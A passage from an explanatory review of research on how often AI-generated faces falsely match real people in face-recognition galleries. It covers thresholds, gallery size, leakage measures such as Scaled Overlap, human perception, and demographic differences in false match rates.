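A purely geometric calculation, by contrast, gives too low a match rate. Ji and colleagues found that 269 dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the gallery's embeddings. If faces were spread evenly over a sphere with that many dimensions, the probability that a given pair would reach the similarity of 0.391 needed for a match would be 1.35 in 100 billion. About one generated face in 200,000 would then match anyone in the gallery. The measured rates are much higher because real faces are not spread evenly. People of similar age, sex and ancestry have embeddings closer together, and generators trained on photographs of people reproduce much of this pattern. Ji and colleagues use the geometric figure only to estimate how much room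 there is for new faces.

### Other matchers, thresholds and galleries

Ji and colleagues tried two other recognition networks, but only on 10,000 faces from their own generator, which they had designed to avoid the gallery. They set each network's threshold to give the same FMR on IJB-B, about 2 in 100,000.

| Matcher | Match threshold | Generated faces matching someone in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
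| ArcFace, trained on Glint360K | 0.391 | 1.1% |
| AdaFace, trained on WebFace4M | 0.387 | 0.4% |
| AdaFace, trained on WebFace12M | 0.354 | 2.5% |

The two AdaFace networks have the same design but different training data. Their error rates appeared equal on the benchmark, yet one matched six times as many faces as the other. This test does not show how much the results for DCFace, Arc2Face or ordinary Vec2Face faces would change with another matcher, and the low rates here apply only to faces made to avoid matches.

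A small change in the threshold can matter even more. Ji and colleagues also tested 100,000 embeddings that they had placed well away from those of real people, without turning them into pictures. Lowering the threshold from 0.360 to 0.319 raised the share that matched someone in the gallery nearly fiftyfold, from 0.09% to 4.4%.

They also enlarged the gallery by half, adding 180,000 people, while keeping the same million generated faces. The share of generated faces that matched someone rose from 1.4% to 2.2%, where proportional growth would have given about 2.1%. This is some evidence that matches between generated and real faces grow roughly as the binomial formula predicts, though again only for faces made to avoid the original gallery.

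Two research groups found very different match rates for the same generator, Vec2Face. Wu and colleagues compared 300,000 Vec2Face identities with the 50,000 real people used to train the generator, and 1,194 identities, or 0.4%, had a similarity score above 0.4. Their smaller gallery explains only part of the difference from Ji and colleagues' 47%. At the false match rate implied by the 47%, about 8% of the faces should have matched someone among 50,000 people, twenty times the share Wu and colleagues found.

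Their threshold was slightly higher, and they may have compared the identities' embeddings instead of the finished images. Small errors in generating an image can bring the face closer to a real person whom the original embedding did not match. Neither paper establishes the cause. When Wu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7 in a separate test of 10,000 Vec2Face identities, none matched anyone in WebFace4M, the larger dataset from which they had taken the people used for training.

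The rate at which AI-generated faces match real people therefore depends on the generator, matcher, threshold and gallery, and it can also depend on what users request. A figure such as "28%" or "0.4%" is not a useful estimate of false blocks without these details.

### Earlier work on StyleGAN

*This Face Does Not Exist... but It Might Be Yours!* (2021) examined a similar question, identity leakage in StyleGAN2, before the current text-to-image systems appeared. The study used five face recognition systems, according to *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* (2025), and found limited leakage, according to *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026).

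Another 2021 paper, *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, compared about 11,000 StyleGAN2 identities with the 70,000 training images in FFHQ. It treated the synthetic faces as new enough to help protect privacy, but also discussed a problem with children's faces, which the generator produces because FFHQ includes them. Recognition networks usually had little training on children's faces and were poor at telling them apart, so a high similarity score could reflect a weak matcher instead of a close resemblance.

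These studies are now mainly of historical interest. They used an old generator and old matchers. They also compared synthetic faces with the generator's training data, but a filter's gallery could contain many people who are not in that data.

### How many different faces can a generator make?

Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, estimated an upper limit on how many distinct people a generator can depict. They divided the area covered by all the generator's faces in the space of embeddings by the area covered by the variation between pictures of a single person.

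If a generator's faces spread over 170 degrees of a circle and each person takes up 10 degrees, there is room for 17 people. A looser match threshold widens both ranges. If it adds 10 degrees to each, there is room for only 9 people (180 divided by 20). Boddeti and colleagues made the equivalent calculation for 512-dimensional embeddings.

At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the researchers estimated an upper limit of 1.43 million people for StyleGAN3 and 11,900 for DCFace. For StyleGAN3, the limit fell to 17,960 at an FMR of 1% and to 562 at 10%. These figures are also historical and depend on some rough assumptions. For example, StyleGAN3 cannot generate the same person twice on request, so the researchers had to take the variation within one person from photographs of real people.

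A generator's capacity does not determine how often its faces match a gallery. A generator could produce only a few hundred different people, none of whom resemble anyone enrolled, or millions who often do. But low variety can concentrate false matches on a few characters. If a generator keeps drawing nearly the same lighthouse keeper, and she resembles Anna, a filter protecting Anna will repeatedly block that character.

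Ji and colleagues' results show that a generator can begin repeating identities well before it runs out of distinct ones to produce. Just over half of the 10,000 DCFace identities matched another DCFace identity at the 0.391 threshold. In a slightly larger set of real people from Glint360K, only about 1% matched someone else in the set. DCFace matched the real gallery at close to the baseline rate even though its faces resembled each other far more than real people do, so a low rate of matches with real people does not show that a generator's faces are varied.

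### What about current commercial generators?

No published study appears to measure how often faces from current commercial generators match a face in a large gallery when ordinary prompts don't name anyone. The closest studies give the generator a particular person to depict.

*NAMESAKES* (2026) tests text-to-image models by prompting them with people's names. The models often reproduce celebrities' faces accurately, but for unfamiliar names they often generate a plausible face from demographic cues. The study helps identify whose faces a model has memorized. It doesn't measure how often an invented face happens to match one of a million other people, because it compares each picture with the person named in the prompt.

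*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) uses a face matcher on pictures from commercial systems, including ChatGPT. The researchers gave the systems photographs of people with part of the face hidden and asked them to fill in the rest. At a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 100, 8.1% of the completed faces failed to match the real person, and at 1 in a million, 52.3% failed. Because the pictures started from real faces, the remaining matches were not chance resemblances.

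The published rates come from research generators, some of which draw faces directly from embeddings. A commercial text-to-image model has different training data, produces larger images and responds to prompts, and any of these differences could raise or lower its match rate. The 24% baseline for real strangers is not a substitute for that rate, because it applies to one matcher and one gallery and assumes that generated faces resemble a sample of real people. The company running a generator could measure the rate by searching its own gallery for matches to faces generated from ordinary requests, but outsiders cannot infer it from the results for DCFace or Vec2Face.

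## Does a match mean copying, chance or visible likeness?

If the filter matches the lighthouse keeper to Anna, whether the match is correct depends on the standard. By the origin standard, it is correct if Anna's name or pictures helped to produce the face; by the perception standard, if people who know Anna would recognize her; and by the score standard, if the similarity score reaches the match threshold. A false block is an error by the origin standard, but an automatic filter can only measure the score.

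### Where the standards disagree

Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress from the production company Particle6, may resemble a real person without having been copied from her. According to ITV News' *Meet Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actress facing backlash in Hollywood* (2025), the Scottish actress Briony Monroe believes that her likeness was used to create the character. In STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*, Monroe says one medieval-themed picture looks strikingly similar to her, and people around her had the same reaction. Particle6 replied that it had developed the character from scratch and had not used Monroe's image or data in any way.

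If the company is right, the picture visibly resembles Monroe, but only by coincidence. The resemblance cannot settle the dispute, though records of how the company made the character might. Social media users also saw a likeness to an actor from *Little Women*, according to The Laconia Daily Sun, so one face can count as a likeness of two people.

A matcher can give a high score to two faces that people wouldn't confuse. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, found such pairs among the highest-scoring matches between generated and real faces. A matcher can also distinguish faces that most people would confuse. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, a neural network was better than people at identifying twins. A filter with a matcher that good might release a picture that the public takes for Anna, because the matcher correctly distinguished the two women.

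A generated face can also score low against the person whose photograph it was made from, or score high against someone it wasn't copied from. In the experiment on removing face masks, commercial generators started from a person's own photograph, but about half of the finished faces failed to match that person at a strict threshold. A high score without copying is harder to recognize, because copying also produces high scores.

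### Early searches for copied people

In *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) looked for copying by counting matches. They trained generative adversarial networks, the leading face generators of the time, on photographs of a known group of people. They also trained a classifier to recognize a much larger group, about 8,600 people in one experiment, that included everyone in the first. The classifier learned from different photographs, so it could not rely on recognizing the ones used to train the generators.

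The researchers then generated about two faces for each person the classifier knew, and had the classifier match every face to the person it most resembled. If the classifier picked a person unusually often, the researchers guessed that the generator had trained on that person's photographs. This worked well when the generator had trained on few people, but was little better than chance when it had trained on 880. People with far more photographs than the others could still be identified even when the training data also included 2,000 other people.

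Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel searched for individual copies by comparing the generated faces in six synthetic datasets with the photographs used to train the generators. They inspected the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each dataset and found apparent copies in all six. Some were slightly altered versions of a training photograph, while others showed what looked like the same person in a different pose or lighting.

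One of the six was DCFace, whose makers had already removed faces that scored too high against the training data. Copies still remained, which is evidence that a score threshold can miss copying as well as flag chance resemblances.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not treat every high score as a copy. Nearly all the retrieved pairs scored above a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. They excluded images of children, images without a face, and pairs that did not convince a human observer. They published only examples on which several observers all agreed.

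This procedure uses both the match score and observers' judgments of likeness to infer where a generated face came from. The inference is persuasive when the image repeats the details of a particular photograph. When only the face is similar, observers cannot tell whether the model copied a real person or produced a lookalike by chance.

### Matches to photographs the generator never used

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* tests whether high similarity scores are good evidence of copying. The researchers used nine synthetic datasets and five matchers, and set each matcher's threshold at an FMR of 0.1% on a standard benchmark, following guidance from the European border agency Frontex. For each synthetic image, they found the most similar photograph in a collection of real ones and counted a match if the score exceeded the threshold.

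In every synthetic dataset, at least 99.9% of the images matched a photograph in CASIA-WebFace, and at least 99.9% matched one in WebFace4M, even when the dataset's generator had used neither collection. The researchers call such matches phantom leakage. The result is unsurprising because the collections are so large. CASIA-WebFace has about 494,000 photographs, so a false match rate of 0.1% would produce an average of 494 false matches per search.

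For CelebA, a smaller collection of celebrity photographs, the result depended mostly on the matcher. The table gives the percentage of images that matched for five of the nine datasets and three of the five matchers. The last column gives the result for all five matchers combined.

| Synthetic dataset | Did its generator train on CelebA? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
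| HyperFace | Yes | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% | 8.8% |
| Digi2Real | Yes | 0.7% | 86.4% | 98.3% | 11.8% |
| DCFace | No | 0.2% | 87.7% | 99.4% | 13.6% |
| CemiFace | No | 0.4% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 19.7% |
| SFace2 | No | 0.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 37.7% |

With the combined matcher, the two generators trained on CelebA had the lowest rates of matches to it of all nine generators. If matches were a good sign of copying, those two should have had the highest rates.

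All three matchers were supposed to have the same false match rate, but one matched almost nothing in CelebA and another matched almost everything, so the rate measured on the benchmark evidently did not hold for these images. The researchers also found that the synthetic datasets resembled CelebA less than they resembled any other collection. Differences in how CelebA's photographs were cropped or processed might contribute to this, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

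### Scaled Overlap

The researchers' alternative is to ask whether synthetic faces are closer to real people than real people are to one another. Their measure, Scaled Overlap, has four steps:

1. For each synthetic image, find the most similar photograph in the real collection and record the score, averaged over the five matchers.
2. For each real photograph, find the most similar photograph of a *different* person in the same collection and record that score in the same way.
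3. For each score from step 1, calculate the percentage of scores from step 2 that are lower.
4. Average these percentages.

In mathematical notation,

$$SO=100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

where *f*<sub>S</sub> is the distribution of the scores from step 1 and *F*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) is the share of scores from step 2 that fall below *x*.

Suppose four real photographs have scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 with their closest strangers, and three synthetic faces have scores of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.50 with their closest real photographs. The synthetic scores exceed 25%, 50% and 100% of the real ones, so the Scaled Overlap, which is the average of these percentages, is about 58.

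The result is 50 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. A result above 50 means synthetic faces tend to be closer to real people than real people are to each other, which the researchers treat as evidence of copying. A larger collection raises the scores in both steps 1 and 2, so size alone should not push the result above 50.

The researchers calculated the measure for single images and, after averaging the embeddings of all of each person's images, for whole identities. These are the highest identity-level results, with one low result for contrast.

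| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | Did the dataset's makers use it? | Single images | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| HyperFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 14.7 | 14.2 |

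Only CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet scored above 50, and each did so only against a collection its makers had used. On these datasets, Scaled Overlap therefore avoided the phantom leakage that the thresholds had produced. Scores below 50 are much less informative. For example, IDiff-Face scored higher than DCFace against WebFace4M, even though DCFace's makers had used that collection and IDiff-Face's had not.

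The leakage in SFace2 and IDNet probably happens because their makers trained the generators with real people's identities as labels, so the generators learned to associate each label with a particular person's face.

CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the input faces that set the identities it drew came from WebFace4M. It scored only 44.4 against CASIA-WebFace and 93.3 against WebFace4M, so the input faces apparently left a much stronger trace than the training data. The nearest equivalent in a commercial generator would be a reference picture uploaded by the user.

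### Real photographs in a synthetic dataset

When the researchers looked at the closest pairs, they found that images 51 to 55 of each CemiFace identity were copies of a real photograph. CemiFace's makers had added the same photograph five times to shift the identity's average. DCFace's makers had done something similar, but with generated images.

The researchers removed the copies, repeated the calculation and reported 0.89 for identities and 0.49 for single images. These figures appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, so they would correspond to 89 and 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The copied photographs therefore explain only a small part of the high result for identities.

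The two results can differ so much because averaging strengthens a resemblance that all the images of an identity share, as it does with gallery photographs. A filter that checks one picture at a time might therefore miss a likeness that would be clear from a series, such as the pages of a comic.

### Why a dataset-level measure cannot judge one picture

Scaled Overlap is an average, so a small number of copies can disappear among many original faces. The researchers mixed real photographs into 100,000 HyperFace images and found that the result rose in a straight line:

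$$SO(p)=(1-p)\,SO_{\text{synth}}+p\,SO_{\text{leak}}$$

Here *p* is the share of copies. If the original images alone would score 10 and the copies alone would score 100, a dataset of 100,000 images in which one in ten is a copy scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. That is far below 50, even though 10,000 of the images show real people.

DCFace may be an example of a dataset that has a low result but still contains copies. Its highest result was 45.3, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel easily found apparent copies among its 100 highest-scoring pairs. A dataset with a high result can also contain faces that aren't copies of anyone's.

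The researchers still recommend similarity scores and human inspection for finding individual copies. They suggest using several matchers, because a single matcher often makes mistakes when faces are distorted, partly hidden or seen from extreme angles.

They also found that, for most synthetic images, the ten most similar real photographs showed six to eight different people. In most datasets, a single person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of images, but the share was 6.6% when SFace2 was compared with CASIA-WebFace.

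The lighthouse keeper's match with Anna looks more like a coincidence if her ten closest photographs show eight different women, while copying is more plausible if all ten show Anna. But a natural lookalike would also resemble many photographs of Anna. An operator who stores only one photograph or one averaged embedding per person couldn't run this check.

Scaled Overlap also requires the generator's training data, which commercial developers often do not disclose. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the real dataset behind a generator from face recognition models trained on synthetic faces. They succeeded in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 14% for a random choice among the seven candidates. Even a correct answer identifies only the dataset, and Anna could be in it without the generator having copied her.

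### How many photographs does a generator need?

The number of photographs of Anna in the training data is more useful evidence about her in particular. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many images of a person a text-to-image model needs in its training data before it can imitate them. They call this number the imitation threshold, which is unrelated to a filter's match threshold.

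The researchers studied 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, who each appeared in anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of training images. They searched the captions for each name and used face recognition to check that the person was in the picture. They then generated 1,000 images of each person from prompts that included the name, and measured how closely these resembled the training photographs. They sorted people by their number of photographs and looked for the point where the resemblance jumped.

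For faces, the jump came at 284 to 626 photographs, depending on the model and the group. The researchers' overall range of 200 to 700 also covers artistic styles. The jump came at fewer photographs for politicians than for celebrities, perhaps because politicians appeared alone in about twice as many photographs.

In a test with 15 human raters, the imitation threshold correctly predicted whether people would see a likeness in 82.5% of cases. The clearest exceptions had identifiable causes:

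- Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 photographs, but the model imitated her well. Captions also called her Thandie Newton, and counting both names brought the total to 12,349.
- Cacee Cobb had 706 photographs, but the model imitated her poorly. She was the only person in just six of them.

The study covered only old models, the newest being Stable Diffusion 2.1. Current generators may need more or fewer photographs to learn a likeness. The study also did not cover uploaded reference pictures, which can supply a likeness the model never learned.

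The results still suggest that a match to a famous person is more likely to come from copying than a match to an obscure one. Suppose a film star's face appears in one of every 10,000 portraits when nobody has asked for it, and the FMR is one in a million. Copying would then produce about 100 times as many matches to her as chance. If another woman has ten photographs in the training data and the model can't draw her even when given her name, nearly every match to her would be a coincidence unless the user had supplied her picture.

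The 1 in 10,000 figure is hypothetical. Verma and colleagues used prompts that named people, so they did not measure how often a famous face appears when nobody asks for it. A low count also doesn't rule out copying, because a model can memorize a particular image, especially if the training data contains many duplicates of it. Still, in a gallery of a million mostly obscure people, chance probably accounts for most matches that users did not ask for.

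### Would people see the likeness?

A chance match could still harm Anna if people believed the picture showed her. Research on human judgement provides little evidence of how often this would happen, partly because most experiments use strangers' faces.

In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2021), 66 online workers judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some pairs consisted of a synthetic face and one of the real faces used to make it. The workers judged these to be the same person about half the time, which might suggest that the synthetic faces revealed little about the originals.

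But the workers also gave that answer for 50.3% of pairs that showed the same person and 52.2% of pairs that showed two different people. They could not do the task even with real photographs, so the experiment cannot show whether the synthetic faces revealed anyone. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognizing unfamiliar faces, but careless answers could have had the same effect.

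The police lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues gave people more help, since the 104 students studied each man's face and had to sort photographs of him correctly before seeing the lineup. When he was in the lineup, 55% picked him, 15% picked someone else and 30% thought he was absent. Even after learning a face, people often failed to recognize it, so human judgment is an imperfect standard for checking a matcher.

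The other five people in each lineup give a baseline for comparison with the closest stranger, the software's best match. With the 500-image gallery, participants picked the closest stranger in 8.2% of trials and each of the others in about 6.4%, so the best match was hardly more convincing. With the largest gallery, the closest stranger stood out clearly, at 20.2% against about 8.5% for each of the others.

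Larger galleries may also increase people's confidence in wrong choices. Participants who picked someone rated their confidence on a ten-point scale, averaging 6.2 with the largest gallery and 5.4 with the 5,000-image one. All of these choices were wrong. When the right man was in the lineup, the average was 7.5.

Training and experience do not remove the difficulty. In earlier research that Argueta and colleagues cite, professional examiners compared a face with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million, and were correct about 70% of the time. Other researchers found that better matching software made the examiners' job harder, because the wrong candidates it returned looked more like the right one.

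None of these experiments tested friends, relatives or fans, who know a face from many occasions and might reject a lookalike that fools a stranger. They might also notice a resemblance that depends on more than the face. Argueta and colleagues saw participants reject genuine photographs of a man because he had changed his hairstyle, while face recognition networks are supposed to rely on more stable features. If the lighthouse keeper has Anna's haircut and usual coat, people might see Anna in a picture that scores well below the threshold, but the same face with cropped grey hair might not remind anyone of her.

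## Which faces and which people are falsely matched most?

If a filter has an FPIR of 1%, the lighthouse keeper's chance of a false block could be far higher or lower than that. It depends on how well the matcher distinguishes women of her age and ancestry, how many such women are in the gallery, and how clear the picture is. It also depends on whether she, or someone enrolled, has the kind of face that often produces false matches.

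### Two groups, one threshold

The basic formula for a search uses the same FMR for everybody. NIST extends it by giving each pair of groups its own rate. For a probe from group *i*,

$$\text{FPIR}_i=1-\prod_j(1-\text{FMR}_{ij})^{n_j}\approx\sum_j n_j\,\text{FMR}_{ij}$$

Here *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of enrolled people from group *j*, and FMR<sub>ij</sub> is the false match rate between faces from groups *i* and *j*. The simpler sum works when false matches are rare. False matches between faces are much more common when the two people are of the same sex and similar age and ancestry. Fingerprint and iris false match rates are thought not to depend on these traits, so the basic formula is enough for them.

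Suppose that a gallery holds 100,000 people and that, at the chosen threshold, the FMR is 4 in 10 million between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men and 1 in 100 million between a woman and a man. If half the gallery is female, the FPIR for a portrait of a woman is about 50,000 × 4/10,000,000 + 50,000 × 1/100,000,000, or 2%. The table gives the results for three galleries.

| Gallery | Portraits of women blocked | Portraits of men blocked | Average, if users request equal numbers |
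|---|---|---|---|
| Half women, half men | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 90% women | 3.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 90% men | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

With the balanced gallery, the filter blocks portraits of women almost four times as often as portraits of men. With the mostly male gallery, it blocks portraits of men more often, although the matcher is still worse at telling women apart. The average risk also depends on what users ask for. If nine in ten portraits show men, the average for the balanced gallery falls from 1.3% to 0.7%, but the risk for a portrait of a woman is still 2%.

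*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) reports the same pattern in real data. The researchers used ArcFace on portraits of about 13,000 people, after removing twins, duplicates and wrongly labelled images. The FMR was almost four times as high between two women as between two men, and about a tenth as high between a woman and a man as between two people of the same sex. The gap between women and men widened when the gallery was mostly female, nearly closed when it was 75% male, and reversed when it was 90% male.

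The formula somewhat overestimated the FPIRs but closely predicted their ratio between the sexes. An operator can therefore trust it more for comparing groups than for predicting the number of false blocks.

The mix of people in the gallery can also make test results hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with a gallery of police photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used too low a threshold, and that people of colour might have been overrepresented in the gallery.

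### Police searches with a balanced gallery

Testing with a gallery that has equal numbers from each group can rule out that second explanation. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (made public in December 2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police used to search their national database. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The testers ran 3,914 searches using photographs of 401 recruited people who were not in the gallery.

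The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight software used the same people and gallery but searched with street video. The table compares the two tests at thresholds that gave similar overall FPIRs.

| People searched for | FPIR, Cognitec, photographs | FPIR, Corsight, street video |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 4.3% |
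| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The average rate of about 3% describes most of these groups poorly. The rate was close to zero for white people and about 10% for Black women. The groups were small, however. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15% for either program.

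Both thresholds were also loose. When the testers raised Cognitec's from 0.80 to 0.85, the overall FPIR fell to 0.2% but was still 1.2% for Black women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 8% of enrolled people.

Some matchers have much smaller differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs and found a range of thresholds at which the software made no errors of either kind. Even when the testers lowered the threshold until the overall FPIR reached 5%, only the differences between age groups were statistically significant. After the Cognitec results, the Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm that could run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

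The Cognitec test also shows how much the average false match rate depends on whom the software searches for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, at a very loose threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches would return a false match if all six groups were searched for equally often. With the same software, gallery and threshold, the figure would be 15% if the searches matched census proportions for England and Wales.

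A generator's default output can be just as unbalanced. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3. After they removed children and some unusable images, an automatic classifier labelled only 5% of the rest as Black. If an operator measured the FPIR on such faces, Black faces would have little effect on the result, even though their FPIR may be the highest.

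### Why one-to-one results do not carry over

NIST's one-to-one tests give some idea of which groups a matcher confuses most. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ten best algorithms had false match rates about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. These ratios are uncertain, partly because mislabelled photographs may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company says the difference between racial groups in practice is only a factor of about 1.5.

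The age pattern was reversed in the British searches, where people aged 42 to 76 had the lowest FPIR with all three programs. The most likely explanation is that the gallery was balanced by sex and ethnicity but not by age. Half of its photographs showed people between 22 and 40, so an older person had fewer people of a similar age to match. This is not certain, because the algorithms and age bands also differed from NIST's.

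If it is right, a filter protecting mostly veteran politicians could have the opposite problem from the one the police have. The lighthouse keeper, who is in her fifties, would then be more likely to be falsely matched than a woman of 25.

According to NIST, algorithms that keep the FPIR flat as the gallery grows also reduce the differences between groups. NIST warns that its group formula does not apply to these algorithms, so an operator using one has to measure each group's FPIR by running searches.

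In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) measured the gap, in standard deviations, between similarity scores for images of the same person and scores for images of different people. With ArcFace, the gap in one-to-one comparisons was slightly wider for African-American women (8.40) than for white women (8.35). In searches, where they used only the most similar image of someone else for each person, the gap was narrower for African-American women (6.93 against 7.28).

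But the collection contained more than twice as many African-American women, which made it easier to find strangers with similar faces. When the researchers used equal numbers of people and photographs, the gaps were almost identical, at 6.82 and 6.84. Most of the apparent reversal therefore came from the unequal numbers enrolled.

### Do blurred faces cause more false matches?

Two studies with very different setups seem to disagree about how image quality affects false positives. Bhatta and colleagues found that blur and low resolution increased them, while Cuellar and colleagues found the most false positives near the original image quality.

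| | Bhatta and colleagues | Cuellar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Photographs of about 26,000 people | StyleGAN3 faces |
| Gallery | Older photographs of the same people | 167 generated faces |
| Was the right person enrolled? | Yes | In about half the searches |
| Match threshold | None | Fixed |
| What counts as a false positive? | A stranger outranks the right person | A wrong face reaches the threshold |
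| Effect of heavy blur | More false positives | Fewer false positives |

In the study by Bhatta and colleagues, damage to the probe image lowered its score against the right person but hardly changed its scores against strangers, so strangers came first more often. With probes shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, a stranger came first in more than 10% of searches for women.

A filter with a fixed threshold would still have falsely matched about as many people as before, because the strangers' scores had barely changed, but it would have missed more enrolled people. In the experiment by Cuellar and colleagues, which did use a fixed threshold, blur made the generated faces less similar to everyone, so false positives fell and misses rose.

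Results from Pangelinan and colleagues support this explanation. When they used a threshold set on good photographs, damage caused misses instead of false matches. They also tried adjusting the threshold for each level of damage to keep the two error rates about equal. With the adjusted threshold and one gallery, the system wrongly accepted around 38% of strangers in the worst images, compared with 0.5% for undamaged photographs.

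If an operator uses one threshold for all faces, blurred faces in the background will probably cause mostly misses. Lowering the threshold to catch them could steeply increase false blocks. Sharp portraits, which generators are good at producing, may be more likely than blurred ones to match someone by chance.

Some kinds of image damage are exceptions. Cuellar and colleagues found that low contrast and high brightness could produce many false positives. If this holds for other matchers, a portrait of the lighthouse keeper in thick fog might be more likely to be falsely matched than one that is slightly out of focus.

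Gallery images with no discernible face can also cause false matches. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes a search for people who appeared in both a training collection and a test benchmark. Of the matches the search flagged, 34.5% were to stored images with no discernible face, such as blank crops, although these made up only 3.3% of the records. Thirty records accounted for 184 of the flags. A filter could have the same problem if its gallery contained such images, especially when its detector mistakes a patch of background for a face. An operator can find and remove these images without knowing anything about the probes.

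### Lambs and wolves

Even with good pictures, some people attract more false matches than others of the same sex, age and ancestry. Researchers call these differences the biometric menagerie, after a classification that Doddington and colleagues introduced in work on speech recognition. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) summarizes the four types:

- Sheep match themselves well and other people poorly.
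- Goats are hard to match, even to themselves.
- Lambs are easy to impersonate.
- Wolves are good at impersonating lambs.

In a resemblance filter, a lamb is an enrolled person whom many generated faces match. Protecting a lamb could cause false blocks for many unrelated users. A wolf is a generated face that matches many enrolled people, and it mainly affects the user who wants to keep generating it.

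The British police tests provide evidence of wolves among real people. At one threshold in the Corsight test, 27 of the 401 people caused all 48 false alerts. If the alerts had fallen on people at random, about 45 people would have caused them. At a stricter threshold, 10 people caused 21 alerts, compared with about 20 people expected by chance. Each person walked past several times on the same day, often in similar light, so the same resemblance could trigger several alerts.

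Group averages can also hide these individuals. At the test's main threshold, the FPIR for Black women was 0.83%, the highest of the six groups. But the software falsely matched only one of the 60 Black women, on about half her walks.

A person may be a wolf with one system and not with another. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) ran twelve exhaustive tests on one set of iris images and found that who fell into each of the four types depended on the system's settings as well as on the people. The study is old and did not use faces, but if face matching behaves similarly, an operator has to look for lambs again after changing the matcher or threshold.

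Attackers can also try to create wolves. A MasterFace attack searches for synthetic faces that each match a large part of the population. An ordinary generator does not search for such faces, so these attacks are not evidence of how often it makes one by accident.

### Are generated faces too average?

If generated faces are unusually average, more of them might be wolves, meaning faces that falsely match many different people. Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average* reports a study in which AI-generated faces tended to be more symmetrical and typical than real ones. Face recognition networks also placed them closer to the centre of the embedding space. The researchers screened out faces with visible flaws and were interested in the most realistic systems, so the result may not hold for every popular image generator.

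That is evidence that some generated faces are average. The article does not report a gallery search, so the idea that such faces cause more false matches is conjecture.

A simulation in *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) illustrates how it could happen. The simulated people's embeddings all lean partly in one shared direction, and a few "hubs" lean much further that way. The simulation's settings imply these typical similarity scores:

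- two ordinary people: 0.19
- a hub and an ordinary person: 0.36
- two hubs: 0.66
- two pictures of the same person: 0.74

At a threshold of 0.6, most pairs of hubs would falsely match. If average-looking faces behave like hubs, a generator that favours such faces would cause extra false blocks, mainly through matches to enrolled people who also look average. But the simulation included hubs by design, so it is not evidence that real embeddings work this way.

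However, average faces may cause fewer false blocks, because a generated face has to closely resemble one particular person to be blocked. An average face might look a little like everyone but lack the distinctive features that would make it closely resemble any one person.

The match rates for DCFace and Vec2Face do not settle the question, because neither came with a measure of how average the faces were.

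StyleGAN3 would allow a more direct test of whether false matches rise as faces become more average, because it has a setting that pulls faces towards the average. At 0 it always produces the same average face, and higher values allow more variety. Cuellar and colleagues kept the setting at 0.7 and compared generated faces only with one another. Researchers could instead vary the setting and compare the generated faces with a fixed gallery of real people.

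## How should the match threshold be set?

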